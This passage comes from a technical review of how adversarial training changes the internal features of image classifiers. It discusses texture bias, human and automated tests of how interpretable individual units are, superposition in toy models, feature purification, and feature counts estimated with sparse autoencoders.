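|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 83.3% | 69.0% | 66.4% |
| Repainted | 16.8% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| Extreme saturation | 20.0% | 23.1% | 51.9% |
| Shuffled, 4 × 4 squares | 51.5% | 33.4% | 20.1% |

The clearest result is for saturated images, where the robust network was more than twice as accurate as either the ordinary or the underfitted network, so its lower starting accuracy can't explain the difference. Its advantage on repainted photographs was only three percentage points on this dataset, but on Tiny ImageNet, a set of smaller pictures, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 18.8%. Shuffling hurt the robust network most, but the underfitted network also did much worse than the ordinary one, so part of the robust network's loss is probably unrelated to shape.

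The robust version of AlexNet relies more on shape than the ordinary version, even though it has more texture detectors. Chen and colleagues silenced the channels of each network one at a time and counted how many of its answers to the conflicting pictures changed. In the ordinary network, silencing a texture channel changed almost twice as many texture-based answers as shape-based ones. In the robust network, it changed about as many of each. The robust channels labelled as texture detectors seem to be general-purpose detectors of simple patterns, which later layers can use to recognise outlines as well as surfaces.

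The labels partly explain the apparent contradiction. Network Dissection has no concept for a single line or a silhouette, so a channel that detects edges gets the nearest available label. In the first layer of the robust AlexNet, for example, a channel labelled "striped" responded most strongly to edges. In the ordinary AlexNet, a channel labelled "spiralled" responded to circular patterns, including clocks and car wheels. Silencing it changed 18 shape-based answers and 22 texture-based ones. A label can therefore be accurate about what activates a channel and still describe its role in the network poorly.

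Training on repainted photographs, without adversarial attacks, can produce the same change. Chen and colleagues also examined a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained only on such photographs. It chose shape 81% of the time, and it too had more colour and texture detectors and fewer object detectors than the ordinary version. Further training on ordinary photographs reversed both changes. Among milder alterations, *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that training with colour distortion, noise and blur reduces reliance on texture, while training on random crops increases it.

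People also recognise objects mainly by shape, so robust networks are closer to people in the cues they use. But robust training shifts single neurons from responding to objects that have everyday names to responding to simple patterns.

### Can people predict what a neuron responds to?

We can measure understanding more directly by testing whether a person who has studied a neuron can predict its response to a new image. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran this test on nine vision models, including an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They drew 84 units at random from each model, choosing a layer first and then a unit within it so that large layers would not dominate the sample.

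In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very weakly. Between the two sets were two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range. The participant had to choose the one that activated the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time. The references were natural photographs in one version of the test and feature visualisations in the other. For each model and version, Zimmermann and colleagues recruited online workers until 63 had passed the attention checks. Each worker completed 40 trials, which gave 30 answers per unit.

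With feature visualisations as references, participants did substantially better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one. They also scored significantly higher on the robust network than on every other model tested this way except GoogLeNet, a 2014 network for which researchers had originally tuned the visualisation method. These measurements confirm that adversarial training makes feature visualisations more informative.

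With natural photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time on every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. Natural photographs were far more helpful than visualisations, even for the robust network. If adversarial training had made the units themselves much easier to understand, the scores with natural photographs should have risen too. The better explanation is that adversarial training mostly improved the visualisations.

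People understood the units less well than even 80% accuracy suggests, because the two photographs came from the extremes of each unit's activation. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the ordinary ResNet-50 and one other model with less extreme photographs. When the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile rather than the very top, accuracy with visualisations fell almost to chance, and accuracy with natural references also dropped sharply. They did not run this harder task on the robust network, so its advantage might not extend beyond the images that activate a unit most.

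*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) identified another weakness in the task through a control experiment. It replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on the ordinary ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, because they could still use the weakly activating references to rule out one of the two photographs. In the original study, participants had scored 83% on the ResNet and 80% on the transformer, but the transformer's score was further above its baseline, by 27 points compared with 23 for the ResNet. The robust ResNet-50 could have a different baseline too, so a small difference between its score and the ordinary version's would be little evidence that either is easier to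 interpret.

### Replacing the participants with a model

Human tests are too expensive to cover every unit in a network. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, gave the same task to DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. Let $s(q,E)$ be the average similarity between a photograph *q* and a set of reference images *E*. Plus and minus signs mark the images that activate the unit strongly and weakly. The estimated probability of a right answer is

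$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big)$$

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and α is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. A unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 trials. The scores agreed closely with the human results, with a correlation of 0.98 across models and 0.80 across individual units. The last term in the brackets also rewards a match between the weakly activating photograph and the weakly activating references, so the automated score allows the same kind of shortcut that Colin and colleagues found in the human test.

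Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, using natural photographs. The models' averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet's was the highest. Among these models, the robust ResNet-50 appears to rank slightly below the ordinary one, although the published chart gives no exact figure.

That is surprising, because two other findings from the same work suggest the score should be higher. Models that were less accurate on ImageNet tended to have more interpretable units (a correlation of about −0.5), and robust networks are much less accurate. The researchers also tracked a ResNet-50 during training and found that its score peaked at about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined as accuracy rose. They suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with complex ones that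 are harder to interpret. If so, the simple detectors that Chen and colleagues found in robust networks should have raised the score. Perhaps they didn't because photographs that share an edge or a texture can otherwise look quite different, which would make such detectors harder to identify from whole photographs.

### Tests that don't depend on single neurons

All of these tests treat the neuron as the unit to study, but a network may store its features in directions that involve many neurons. Colin and colleagues therefore used SAEs to extract features from six vision transformers, and replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that can't be solved by elimination. In one task, participants clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to be active, and in the other, they described the feature in their own words.

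The study covered 13,400 responses from 377 people. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, scores ranged from 71 to 86. DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision model, scored lowest, yet participants were more confident in their descriptions of its features than of any other model's. People can therefore find a feature clear when they have misunderstood it, which is a reason for caution about the clean pictures from robust networks. The features that people understood best tended to be active in a small part of the image.

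The study did not compare adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones, so it doesn't establish whether robustness makes such features easier to understand. There is some evidence that robustness makes them easier to extract. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that SAEs reconstruct the activations of more robust classifiers more accurately at a given level of sparsity.

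## Superposition and why it makes a network easier to attack

SAEs may reconstruct the activations of robust classifiers more accurately because those classifiers have less superposition. Several researchers think that superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions, is one reason adversarial examples exist. If so, training a network to resist attacks should reduce the overlap between its features and make them easier to tell apart. Most of the evidence for this comes from networks so small that researchers know every feature in advance.

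### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues built the standard example. Its input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one per feature. Most features are absent from most inputs, so each number is zero with probability *S* (the sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into *m* hidden units, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

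Training minimises the squared difference between *x* and *x′*. Column *i* of *W*, written $W_i$, is the direction in which the hidden layer stores feature *i*. Putting the first equation into the second gives the output for that feature:

$$x'_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|W_i\|^2x_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(W_i\cdot W_j)\,x_j+b_i\Big)$$

The first term is the feature itself. The sum is the interference from the other active features, each of which contributes in proportion to the overlap between its direction and $W_i$.

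The smallest case of superposition has two features and one hidden unit, with weights of 1 and −1. The hidden unit holds $x_1 - x_2$, and with no bias the two outputs are ReLU($x_1 - x_2$) and ReLU($x_2 - x_1$). If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If both are active at 0.8, they cancel and the network outputs two zeros. At 90% sparsity, exactly one feature is active in 18% of inputs and both are active in only 1%, so the network stores two features in one dimension and they rarely interfere. Elhage and colleagues call two features in opposite directions an antipodal pair.

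The ReLU makes this possible. Without it, the second output in the first case would be −0.8 instead of 0. Elhage and colleagues show that storing more features than dimensions never improves a purely linear network, because the interference increases the loss more than the extra features reduce it. A ReLU removes negative interference whenever the affected feature is absent, and a slightly negative bias *b* also removes small positive interference. With two hidden units and five features, their network stored only the two most important features when all five were always active. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

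They measure superposition by features per dimension, which is the sum of the squared weights in *W* divided by the number of hidden units. The sum roughly counts the stored features, because the column of a stored feature has a length of about 1 and the column of an ignored feature has a length of about 0.

### Interference on ordinary inputs and under attack

Suppose a target feature overlaps with *k* other features. All the directions have length 1, and the dot product of the target's direction with each of the others is either *c* or −*c*. An attacker may change the input by a vector δ of length ε. Before the bias and the ReLU, the target's read-out changes by

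$$\delta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{k}(\pm c)\,\delta_j\;\le\;\epsilon\sqrt{1+kc^2}$$

The attacker reaches this maximum by changing each feature in proportion to its effect on the read-out. With *c* = 0.1 and *k* = 100, the maximum is 1.41ε. The attack changes the target by 0.71ε and each of the other features by only 0.07ε, but together the hundred small changes move the read-out as much as the large one does. Without superposition, an attack of the same size could move the read-out by at most ε.

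The attacker can also leave the target unchanged and change only the other hundred features. This moves the target's read-out by $\epsilon c\sqrt{k}$, which here equals ε. The network then detects a feature that nobody added to the input. Without superposition, changing the other features would not move the target's read-out.

On ordinary inputs, only a few of the hundred features are active, and their positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. If the signs are random, the interference is typically about *c* times the length of the input, or a tenth of that length. An attacker who picks the signs gets ten times as much interference from a change of the same length, so a change a tenth as long as the input can cause as much interference as the input normally does. Training adjusts the bias to remove the ordinary amount of interference, but not the extra interference that the attack adds.

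The effect is larger if the limit applies to each feature separately, as it does to each pixel in many image attacks. The attacker can then change all 101 features by the full ε, which moves the read-out by ε(1 + *kc*), or 11ε. Small changes add up in the same way in a linear classifier with many weak inputs, which makes it easy to attack.

Elhage and colleagues also define the share of a dimension that each feature has to itself. In this example, where directions have length 1, that share is 1/(1 + *kc*²), or one half. The attack's maximum effect is therefore ε divided by the square root of the feature's share, so it should grow with the number of features per dimension. In their experiments, attacks were limited to 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. But they were reluctant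 to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because there are convincing explanations that don't involve it.

### Training the toy model against attacks

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis extended these experiments with a model of 100 equally important features and 20 hidden units. They first trained 30 ordinary models at different sparsities, and vulnerability again rose with the number of features per dimension. Changing the sparsity also changes the data on which the attacks are measured, which weakens the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should, if anything, hide the effect, since an input with fewer active features gives an attacker fewer open ReLUs to exploit.

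Their second experiment avoids most of the problem by comparing ordinary and adversarially trained models at the same sparsity. Half of the adversarial training loss came from clean inputs and half from attacked ones, and the attack vectors were a tenth as long as the input. Adversarial training made the models less vulnerable and reduced the number of features per dimension. The paper's formula for features per dimension divides by *n*, its symbol for the number of features, but the divisor has to be the number of hidden units. In one pair of models they examined closely, the average interference between features was about half as large in the robust model.

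Gorton and Lewis explain this informally. Ordinary training reduces average interference on the training data, so a network can keep overlaps that rarely matter. Adversarial training reduces worst-case interference, and an attacker can make any overlap matter. But in an earlier trial, Elhage and colleagues found that adversarial training eliminated superposition completely only when the attacks were 80% as long as the input.

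Two of Gorton and Lewis's results don't fit a simple link between the amount of superposition and vulnerability. Vulnerability dropped sharply when the models arranged their features in antipodal pairs, although they still had about two features per dimension. The adversarially trained models were also often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict. The formula above doesn't explain the drop with antipodal pairs, because it gives 1.41ε for such a pair (*k* = 1, *c* = −1), the same as for a hundred faint overlaps. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are harder to attack than others with the same amount of superposition, but they don't explain the drop.

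The toy model also can't show whether single neurons become easier to read. Its hidden layer has no ReLU, so, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the layer can be rotated without changing what the model does. The rotation does change what each unit responds to, as it does in AlexNet. Less superposition lets more features have their own neurons, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Which features disappear

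A network can reduce superposition by storing fewer features. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi tested whether the features that adversarial training removes are the non-robust ones, using the same model of 100 features and 20 hidden units. A feature counted as dropped if its column in *W* was shorter than 0.01. Adversarially trained models dropped more features than ordinary ones at all four sparsities tested, from 78% to 90%. Elimadi chose this range because the difference disappears at 70% or below, where both kinds of model drop most features, and at 98% or above, where both keep them all.

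Elimadi then used two kinds of features to find out which ones a model drops. When active, 30 "robust" features had values of up to 6, and 70 "non-robust" ones had values of up to 0.2. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every sparsity. The ordinary model dropped none at 88% and 90% sparsity.

This result is very clean, but the design makes it almost inevitable. The attacks were a tenth as long as the average input, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4 with these settings. That is several times larger than a feature that never exceeds 0.2, so an attack can easily erase or fake such a feature, and storing it is of little use under attack. Unlike the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, Elimadi's are non-robust only because they are weak, and the task has no labels to predict, as the paper acknowledges. The robust model also stored its remaining 30 features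 in 20 hidden units, so it still had superposition.

The first experiment is harder to explain this way. All 100 features had the same distribution, so none was weaker or less robust than the others before training began. Adversarial training still made the model drop more of them. The more likely cause is that each additional feature overlaps with the rest, and adversarial training increases the loss from that overlap. Elimadi reports that the dropped features had more harmful interference than those the model kept, but the published formula doesn't measure this. It multiplies *W* by its transpose in the order that compares the 20 hidden units with each other, whereas comparing the 100 features requires the opposite order.

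### Attacks that follow the overlaps

Whether a feature is robust may therefore depend on how the network stores it as well as on the data. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. The same feature can be robust if its direction is perpendicular to the directions that decide the answer, and fragile if it overlaps with them.

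They tested this on a small network that receives evidence for several classes and has to name the class with the most evidence in total. All the evidence passes through a narrow hidden layer. Because the correct answer is just the largest total, the researchers can recompute it after every attack, and so distinguish a real mistake from a change that makes a different class correct. The attack that best moves the network from class A to class B is

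$$\delta\;\propto\;W_e^{\top}(w_B-w_A)$$

where $W_e$ maps the evidence into the hidden layer, and $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. An attacker should therefore change evidence for unrelated classes too, in proportion to how much their directions overlap with the difference between A and B. Attacks found by ordinary trial along the gradient closely matched this prediction. Their cosine similarity to it was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0.

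When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network gave each class a perpendicular direction, and 1,000 attempts at each attack size produced no adversarial examples. Any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer. As the number of classes per dimension increased, accuracy under attack fell sharply:

| Width of the hidden layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
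|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With four classes per dimension, the wider layer was three times as accurate as the narrower one, so accuracy doesn't depend only on that ratio.

The overlaps can also explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. When evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations in the data led all the networks to nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred.

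Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer and trained it on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. When the layer had two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect the other classes' scores, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. Widening the layer therefore removed most of the interference there, but it hardly made the network more robust. Accuracy on ordinary images rose from 58% to 89%, while accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Of the images the network normally got right, the share it still classified correctly under attack fell from about 20% to 15%.

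Stevinson and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that the vulnerability isn't just due to a lack of capacity. The figures are also evidence against superposition in the final layer being the main weakness of an image classifier. Earlier layers might still have enough superposition to cause the problem, but the experiment didn't change those layers. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but not necessary, and they leave the effect of adversarial training to future work.

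### Feature purification

Other theories explain adversarial fragility without superposition. *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) derives it from classifiers' compression of their inputs, as when a digit classifier reduces 784 pixel values to ten scores. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, trace it to how gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a network's weights. Their theory also explains differently what adversarial training does to features.

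They study a network with one hidden layer whose inputs combine a few active features out of *d* possible ones. All the features are perpendicular, and there are no more of them than there are input dimensions, so none has to overlap. The network has to say whether a weighted sum of the active features is positive or negative. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that after ordinary training many neurons have weights of roughly this form, where *s* is the number of features active in a typical input:

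$$w\;\approx\;M_j+\frac{s}{d}\sum_{j'\neq j}\pm M_{j'}$$

The neuron has mostly learned a single feature, $M_j$, but it also has a faint trace of all the others, called a dense mixture. Each step of gradient descent adds a little of every feature, because every feature correlates with the correct answer on average.

The mixture hardly affects a neuron's response to ordinary inputs. If 20 out of 10,000 features are active, each trace has a weight of about 0.002. An ordinary input of length 1 changes the neuron's sum through the mixture by about 0.002, because few features are active and their effects partly cancel. But a disturbance of length 1 that follows the mixture changes the sum by about 0.2, a hundred times as much. All the neurons have roughly the same mixture, so one disturbance pushes them all the same way. The mixture depends on the data and not on a network's random starting weights,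 so the same disturbance also works on other networks.

Ordinary training leaves the mixture in place, even with unlimited data, because the mixture barely affects ordinary inputs. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, for large enough networks, adversarial training raises accuracy under attack from almost zero to almost perfect while changing only a tiny part of the weights. It does this by removing the mixture from each feature, not by learning new robust features or removing existing non-robust ones.

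This seems to contradict Elimadi's result, in which adversarial training removed 70 features outright, but the set-ups differ. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, an active feature is always stronger than the largest attack, so an attacker can't simply erase it, and the network has room for every feature. Elimadi's model had five times as many features as hidden units, and most of the features were much weaker than the attack. A real network could plausibly do both, dropping features too weak to defend and purifying the others.

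Allen-Zhu and Li also tested their theory on CIFAR-10. They found that most neurons in AlexNet and ResNet-34 had similar weights before and after adversarial training, and pictures of what deeper neurons in a ResNet respond to changed from a car mixed with other patterns to a clearer car. The weights may have stayed similar partly because adversarial training started from a network that had already had ordinary training, which makes small changes more likely than starting from scratch. Adversarial training raised the ResNet-34's accuracy under attack from zero to over 42%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from over 80% to over 65%. Removing useless mixtures shouldn't reduce accuracy on ordinary images, so adversarial training probably removed something useful as well.

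### Easier to read, or just less to read?

If adversarial training works mainly by dropping features, the resulting network might be easier to interpret only because it represents less. Reduced superposition alone doesn't show progress in interpretability, since a network that stored no features would have no superposition. Purification would be a better improvement because the network would keep the same features and each would be easier to isolate.

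It is hard to tell from the toy experiments whether robust models have less interference because they drop features or because they move them apart. Gorton and Lewis found that average interference halved. If that average includes dropped features, whose overlaps are zero, keeping 71 of 100 features is enough to halve it, because only about half of all pairs then consist of two stored features. The remaining features need not have moved apart, and Gorton and Lewis found that the robust models arranged their features in a very similar way to the ordinary ones. A better measure would be the interference between features that both models store.

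Elimadi's planted features also make dropping weak features look less harmful than it might be in practice. Of the 100 features, 70 were weak, and together they carried only about 0.3% of the total squared signal, which is what the model's loss measures. The model could therefore discard them and still rebuild its inputs almost perfectly. Weak signals can matter much more in classification, as the imperceptible patterns did in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues.

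How serious the objection is depends on which network someone wants to understand. If people are going to use the robust network itself, having fewer features to inspect is an advantage, because the missing ones no longer affect its behaviour. The drawback is whatever the network can no longer do. But if people keep using the ordinary network and study the robust one instead, they will miss the features that the robust network dropped. The objection also doesn't apply where adversarial training adds features, which Bereska and colleagues found can happen.

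A fair comparison needs two networks that perform the same task equally well, and this has to be checked for each task. Elimadi found that after adversarial training, the language model GPT-2 Small was still more than 99% accurate at working out which of two people a sentence refers to. But on a task that requires a later year than the one in the prompt, it scored 0.44, compared with 0.67 for a version that had the same amount of ordinary training. Weaker ability could therefore explain simpler internals on the second task, but not on the first.

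## Counting features in real networks after adversarial training

Researchers choose the features in a toy model, but they have no complete list of the features in a network trained on photographs, so any claim about its superposition is an estimate. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis estimate that adversarial training reduces superposition in an ImageNet classifier. Bereska and colleagues find that adversarial training can reduce or increase the number of features, depending on the task, the size of the network and the layer. Both groups use SAEs, but they calculate different quantities from them.

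### Reconstruction error as a proxy

Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on the output of each of the four stages of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. They used four versions of the network that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. One had ordinary training, and the other three had adversarial training against alterations with a Euclidean length of up to 1, 3 or 5. Their main comparison uses TopK SAEs, which keep the *k* largest entries of the code and set the rest to zero. Setting *k* to 8, 16 or 32 fixes the sparsity, so the networks can be compared by reconstruction error alone. At each sparsity, the more robust networks had lower error.

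Gorton and Lewis give three reasons why superposition should raise the error. A network with more superposition has more features for the SAE to learn. More of those features will be active on any one input, while the code still allows only *k* entries. When feature directions are crowded together, the SAE may represent one strong feature as weak activity in several others, or leave weak features out. Gorton and Lewis have no hypothesis for what else about a robust network could lower the error. They add that their theory deserves credit for predicting a surprising result, even if someone later finds another explanation.

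The argument needs only the SAE's error to grow with superposition, so it can hold even if the SAE doesn't find the right features. That is a strength, because a low error is poor evidence that an SAE has found them. When Korznikov and colleagues made all their artificial features equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features, with one finding just 3 out of 3,200. TopK, the design behind Gorton and Lewis's main result, recovered 99.9% of the features, so they chose a good SAE.

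Gorton and Lewis also counted how many SAE entries were active on ordinary and attacked images. In the last stage, the average was 126 for ordinary images, 128 under a weak attack and 351 under a stronger one. They expected an increase, because an attack that works through interference has to activate many features slightly. But an SAE trained on ordinary images might need more entries for any unusual input, so images with random noise of the same size would have been a useful control.

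### Fewer dimensions or less overlap?

The error can also fall because activations vary in fewer independent ways, which makes them easier to rebuild from a few entries whether or not any features overlap.

Suppose a layer has 100 channels, each normally distributed with a variance of 1. In one network the channels vary independently. In another they form ten groups of ten exact copies, so only ten values vary independently. Neither network has superposition, because neither has more features than dimensions and all the feature directions are perpendicular. An SAE with eight active entries is then used on each network. In the first, an SAE whose entries match the channels can keep the eight largest of 100 values, which account for about 38% of the variance. In the second, one entry can reconstruct a whole group, so the SAE keeps the eight largest of ten values, or about 99% of the variance.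 The SAE's error is therefore about 62% in the first network and 1% in the second, even though neither has superposition.

Gorton and Lewis standardised each network's activations using their mean and standard deviation. This rules out an explanation based on the size of the activations, but it doesn't remove copies. In the example, every channel already has the same variance.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves an extreme version of this point. If all the activations lie on one line, with direction *v*, infinitely many TopK SAEs can rebuild them with no error at all. One way is to use two directions that lean away from the line on opposite sides:

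$$d_{\pm}=\cos\theta\,v\pm\sin\theta\,u,\qquad a v=\frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-)$$

Here *u* is perpendicular to *v*, and *a* is the position along the line. The sideways parts cancel for any angle θ below 90°, even when both directions are almost perpendicular to the line they rebuild. Negative values of *a* also need the two opposite directions. An SAE can therefore get a perfect score on low-dimensional activations with the wrong dictionary.

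Some evidence suggests that robust networks have lower-dimensional activations. In *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022) examined classifiers from the same public collection that Gorton and Lewis used. They called a channel redundant if its pattern of activity across an image had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with another channel's. More robust networks had more redundant channels, especially among the larger networks. Carletti and colleagues conclude that adversarial training lowers the effective number of channels, which the example above requires.

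Their measure may exaggerate the effect, though, because it doesn't subtract each channel's average. They also found that robust networks have more channels that are active at nearly every position in every image. If two such channels both averaged 10 and varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, their cosine similarity would be 0.99. Standardising removes the average of 10 and most of the apparent redundancy.

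Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, avoided this problem by using principal component analysis. This method subtracts the averages and then finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the activations vary along them. The variance along the *n*th direction falls roughly as

$$\lambda_n\propto n^{-\alpha}$$

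A larger α means fewer directions hold most of the variance. With 1,000 directions, for example, the first ten hold 8% of the variance if α is 0.5 and 17% if it is 0.7. Kong and colleagues compared robust and ordinary versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on about 2,800 photographs. The robust versions had only a slightly larger α across the layers. Their robust ResNet-18 was trained against changes of at most half a brightness level per pixel, which is weaker than any of the attacks used to train Gorton and Lewis's robust networks, so the difference could be larger in those networks.

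Lower dimension is therefore a serious alternative explanation, but nobody knows how much of the fall in error it accounts for. One test would be to train the same SAEs on random Gaussian data with the same variances and correlations as each network's activations. This data would have the same dimension as the activations but no sparse features. If the error fell as much between the data matched to the ordinary networks and the data matched to the robust ones, superposition would not be needed to explain the result.

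Even if robust networks use fewer dimensions, that may not be why they are robust. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019) describes an experiment that pushed the effective rank of ResNet-18's weights up or down late in adversarial training. A matrix with a higher effective rank spreads its effect over more directions. Pushing the rank up gave better accuracy under attack than pushing it down or leaving it alone.

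The four networks also differ in accuracy. Carletti and colleagues report that ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 65% with an attack limit of 0.5 and 46% with a limit of 5. A network that distinguishes fewer things may be easier to reconstruct for that reason alone. But when Carletti and colleagues retrained only the final layer of the most robust version on ordinary photographs, accuracy rose from 46% to 49%, while accuracy under attack fell from 22% to 17%. The earlier layers still carried useful but fragile information that the robust classifier did not use, and an SAE trained on those layers has to reconstruct that information too.

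### Effective features

Bereska and colleagues don't use the reconstruction error. They look at how the SAE's activity is divided among its entries. They add up each entry's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all entries, which gives its share $p_i$. They then compute

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,\qquad F=e^{H},\qquad \psi=\frac{F}{N}$$

*H* is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a total is divided. *F* is the number of effective features, and *N* is the number of neurons in the layer (or channels, in a convolutional network). Bereska and colleagues say that a layer has superposition when ψ is above 1.

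Take a layer with two neurons and an SAE that finds four features in it. The result depends on how evenly the activity is divided:

| Shares of total activity | Entropy *H* | Effective features *F* | Features per neuron ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.39 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.94 | 2.56 | 1.28 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.17 | 1.18 | 0.59 |

In the first row, four equally important features share two neurons, and ψ is 2, as expected. The last row also has four features in two dimensions, so their directions must still overlap, but ψ is below 1 because the measure is designed to give little weight to features that are rarely or weakly active. But such features may matter a great deal to someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

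*F* can also rise without the network gaining features. It is 56% higher in the first row than in the second, although the layer has the same four features in both. The formula uses only the activations, not the directions $d_i$, so if adversarial training moved features apart without changing how active they were, interference would fall and *F* would stay the same. Bereska and colleagues describe *F* as a proxy for the complexity of a representation, and recommend using it to compare networks measured in the same way, not as a literal count.

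They tested the measure on 100 toy models that each compressed 20 features into five neurons. Values computed through an SAE had a correlation of 0.94 with values computed directly from the models' weights. They then checked whether a larger dictionary always finds more features, using networks with 64 hidden neurons on a simple artificial task. The count levelled off as the dictionary grew when the sparsity penalty λ was 0.1 or more, but kept rising when it was 0.01 because the SAE split single features into ever finer ones.

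The adversarial training experiments used a penalty of 0.1, the weakest in that test at which the count levelled off. The right penalty also depends on the size of the activations. Doubling every activation quadruples the squared reconstruction error but only doubles the sparsity penalty, which favours keeping extra entries active in the SAE. Unless the activations are first put on the same scale, a change in their size could look like a change in the number of features.

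### More features on easy tasks, fewer on hard ones

Bereska and colleagues trained simple fully connected and small convolutional networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They varied the number of classes from two to ten and the strength of the training attacks from zero to 0.3 in steps of 0.1. If networks are vulnerable because of superposition, as Elhage and colleagues suggested, adversarial training should always reduce the number of effective features.

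The effect of adversarial training on the number of features depended on how many classes the task had. On two-class tasks, the number rose to as much as twice that of the ordinary network. On ten-class tasks, it fell by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the early layers. On three-class tasks, training with weak attacks increased the number, while training with strong attacks reduced it below the ordinary network's level. Results on Fashion-MNIST, the harder of the two datasets, leaned more towards reduction.

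Network size also mattered. Single-layer networks with eight hidden units or filters lost features on every task, while those with 512 hidden units or 64 filters gained features even on ten-class tasks. Bereska and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. In what they call the abundance regime, the network has spare capacity and adversarial training adds features that help with defence. In the scarcity regime, there is no spare capacity and the network has to lose features.

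Bereska and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10's ten classes. The number of effective features fell by up to 50% in the early layers, hardly changed in the middle layers, and rose to as much as four times its original level in the deep layers. When they cut the network to a quarter of its normal width, the deep layers no longer gained features, but the early layers still lost some. They suggest that early layers have to drop features because they process fine details that are easy to attack, while deep layers can safely add features because they represent more meaningful properties.

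They also report a single trend for each width, with wider ResNets gaining far more features. Each trend mostly reflects the deepest layers, because they weight each layer by its number of parameters when averaging, and the last of ResNet-18's four stages has about three quarters of the parameters. An investigator reading the early layers would find fewer features there, despite the large overall increase.

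Capacity and difficulty don't explain all of the results. Fully connected networks sometimes had fewer effective features with two classes than with three, against the general pattern. The first layer lost the most features in fully connected networks, but the second layer lost the most in convolutional ones, and Bereska and colleagues have no explanation for the difference. The feature counts for attacked and ordinary images were sometimes close and sometimes far apart.

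These results are a problem for the idea that robust networks look clearer simply because they represent less. If that were the whole reason, a network that gained features should not look clearer. Bereska and colleagues suggest that adversarial training might replace uninterpretable shortcuts with a larger number of features that people recognise, or that it might make networks more interpretable only when it reduces the number of features. Their measure can't distinguish between these possibilities because it doesn't assess whether a person could understand a feature. A more direct test would be to give people the same prediction task on robust two-class and ten-class networks.

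### Do the two results conflict?

The main findings of Bereska and colleagues are compatible with those of Gorton and Lewis. ResNet-18 is a small network for a task with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so Bereska and colleagues would expect adversarial training to reduce the number of features, as Gorton and Lewis think it does. The toy model that Gorton and Lewis trained against attacks also had little spare capacity, and it lost features too.

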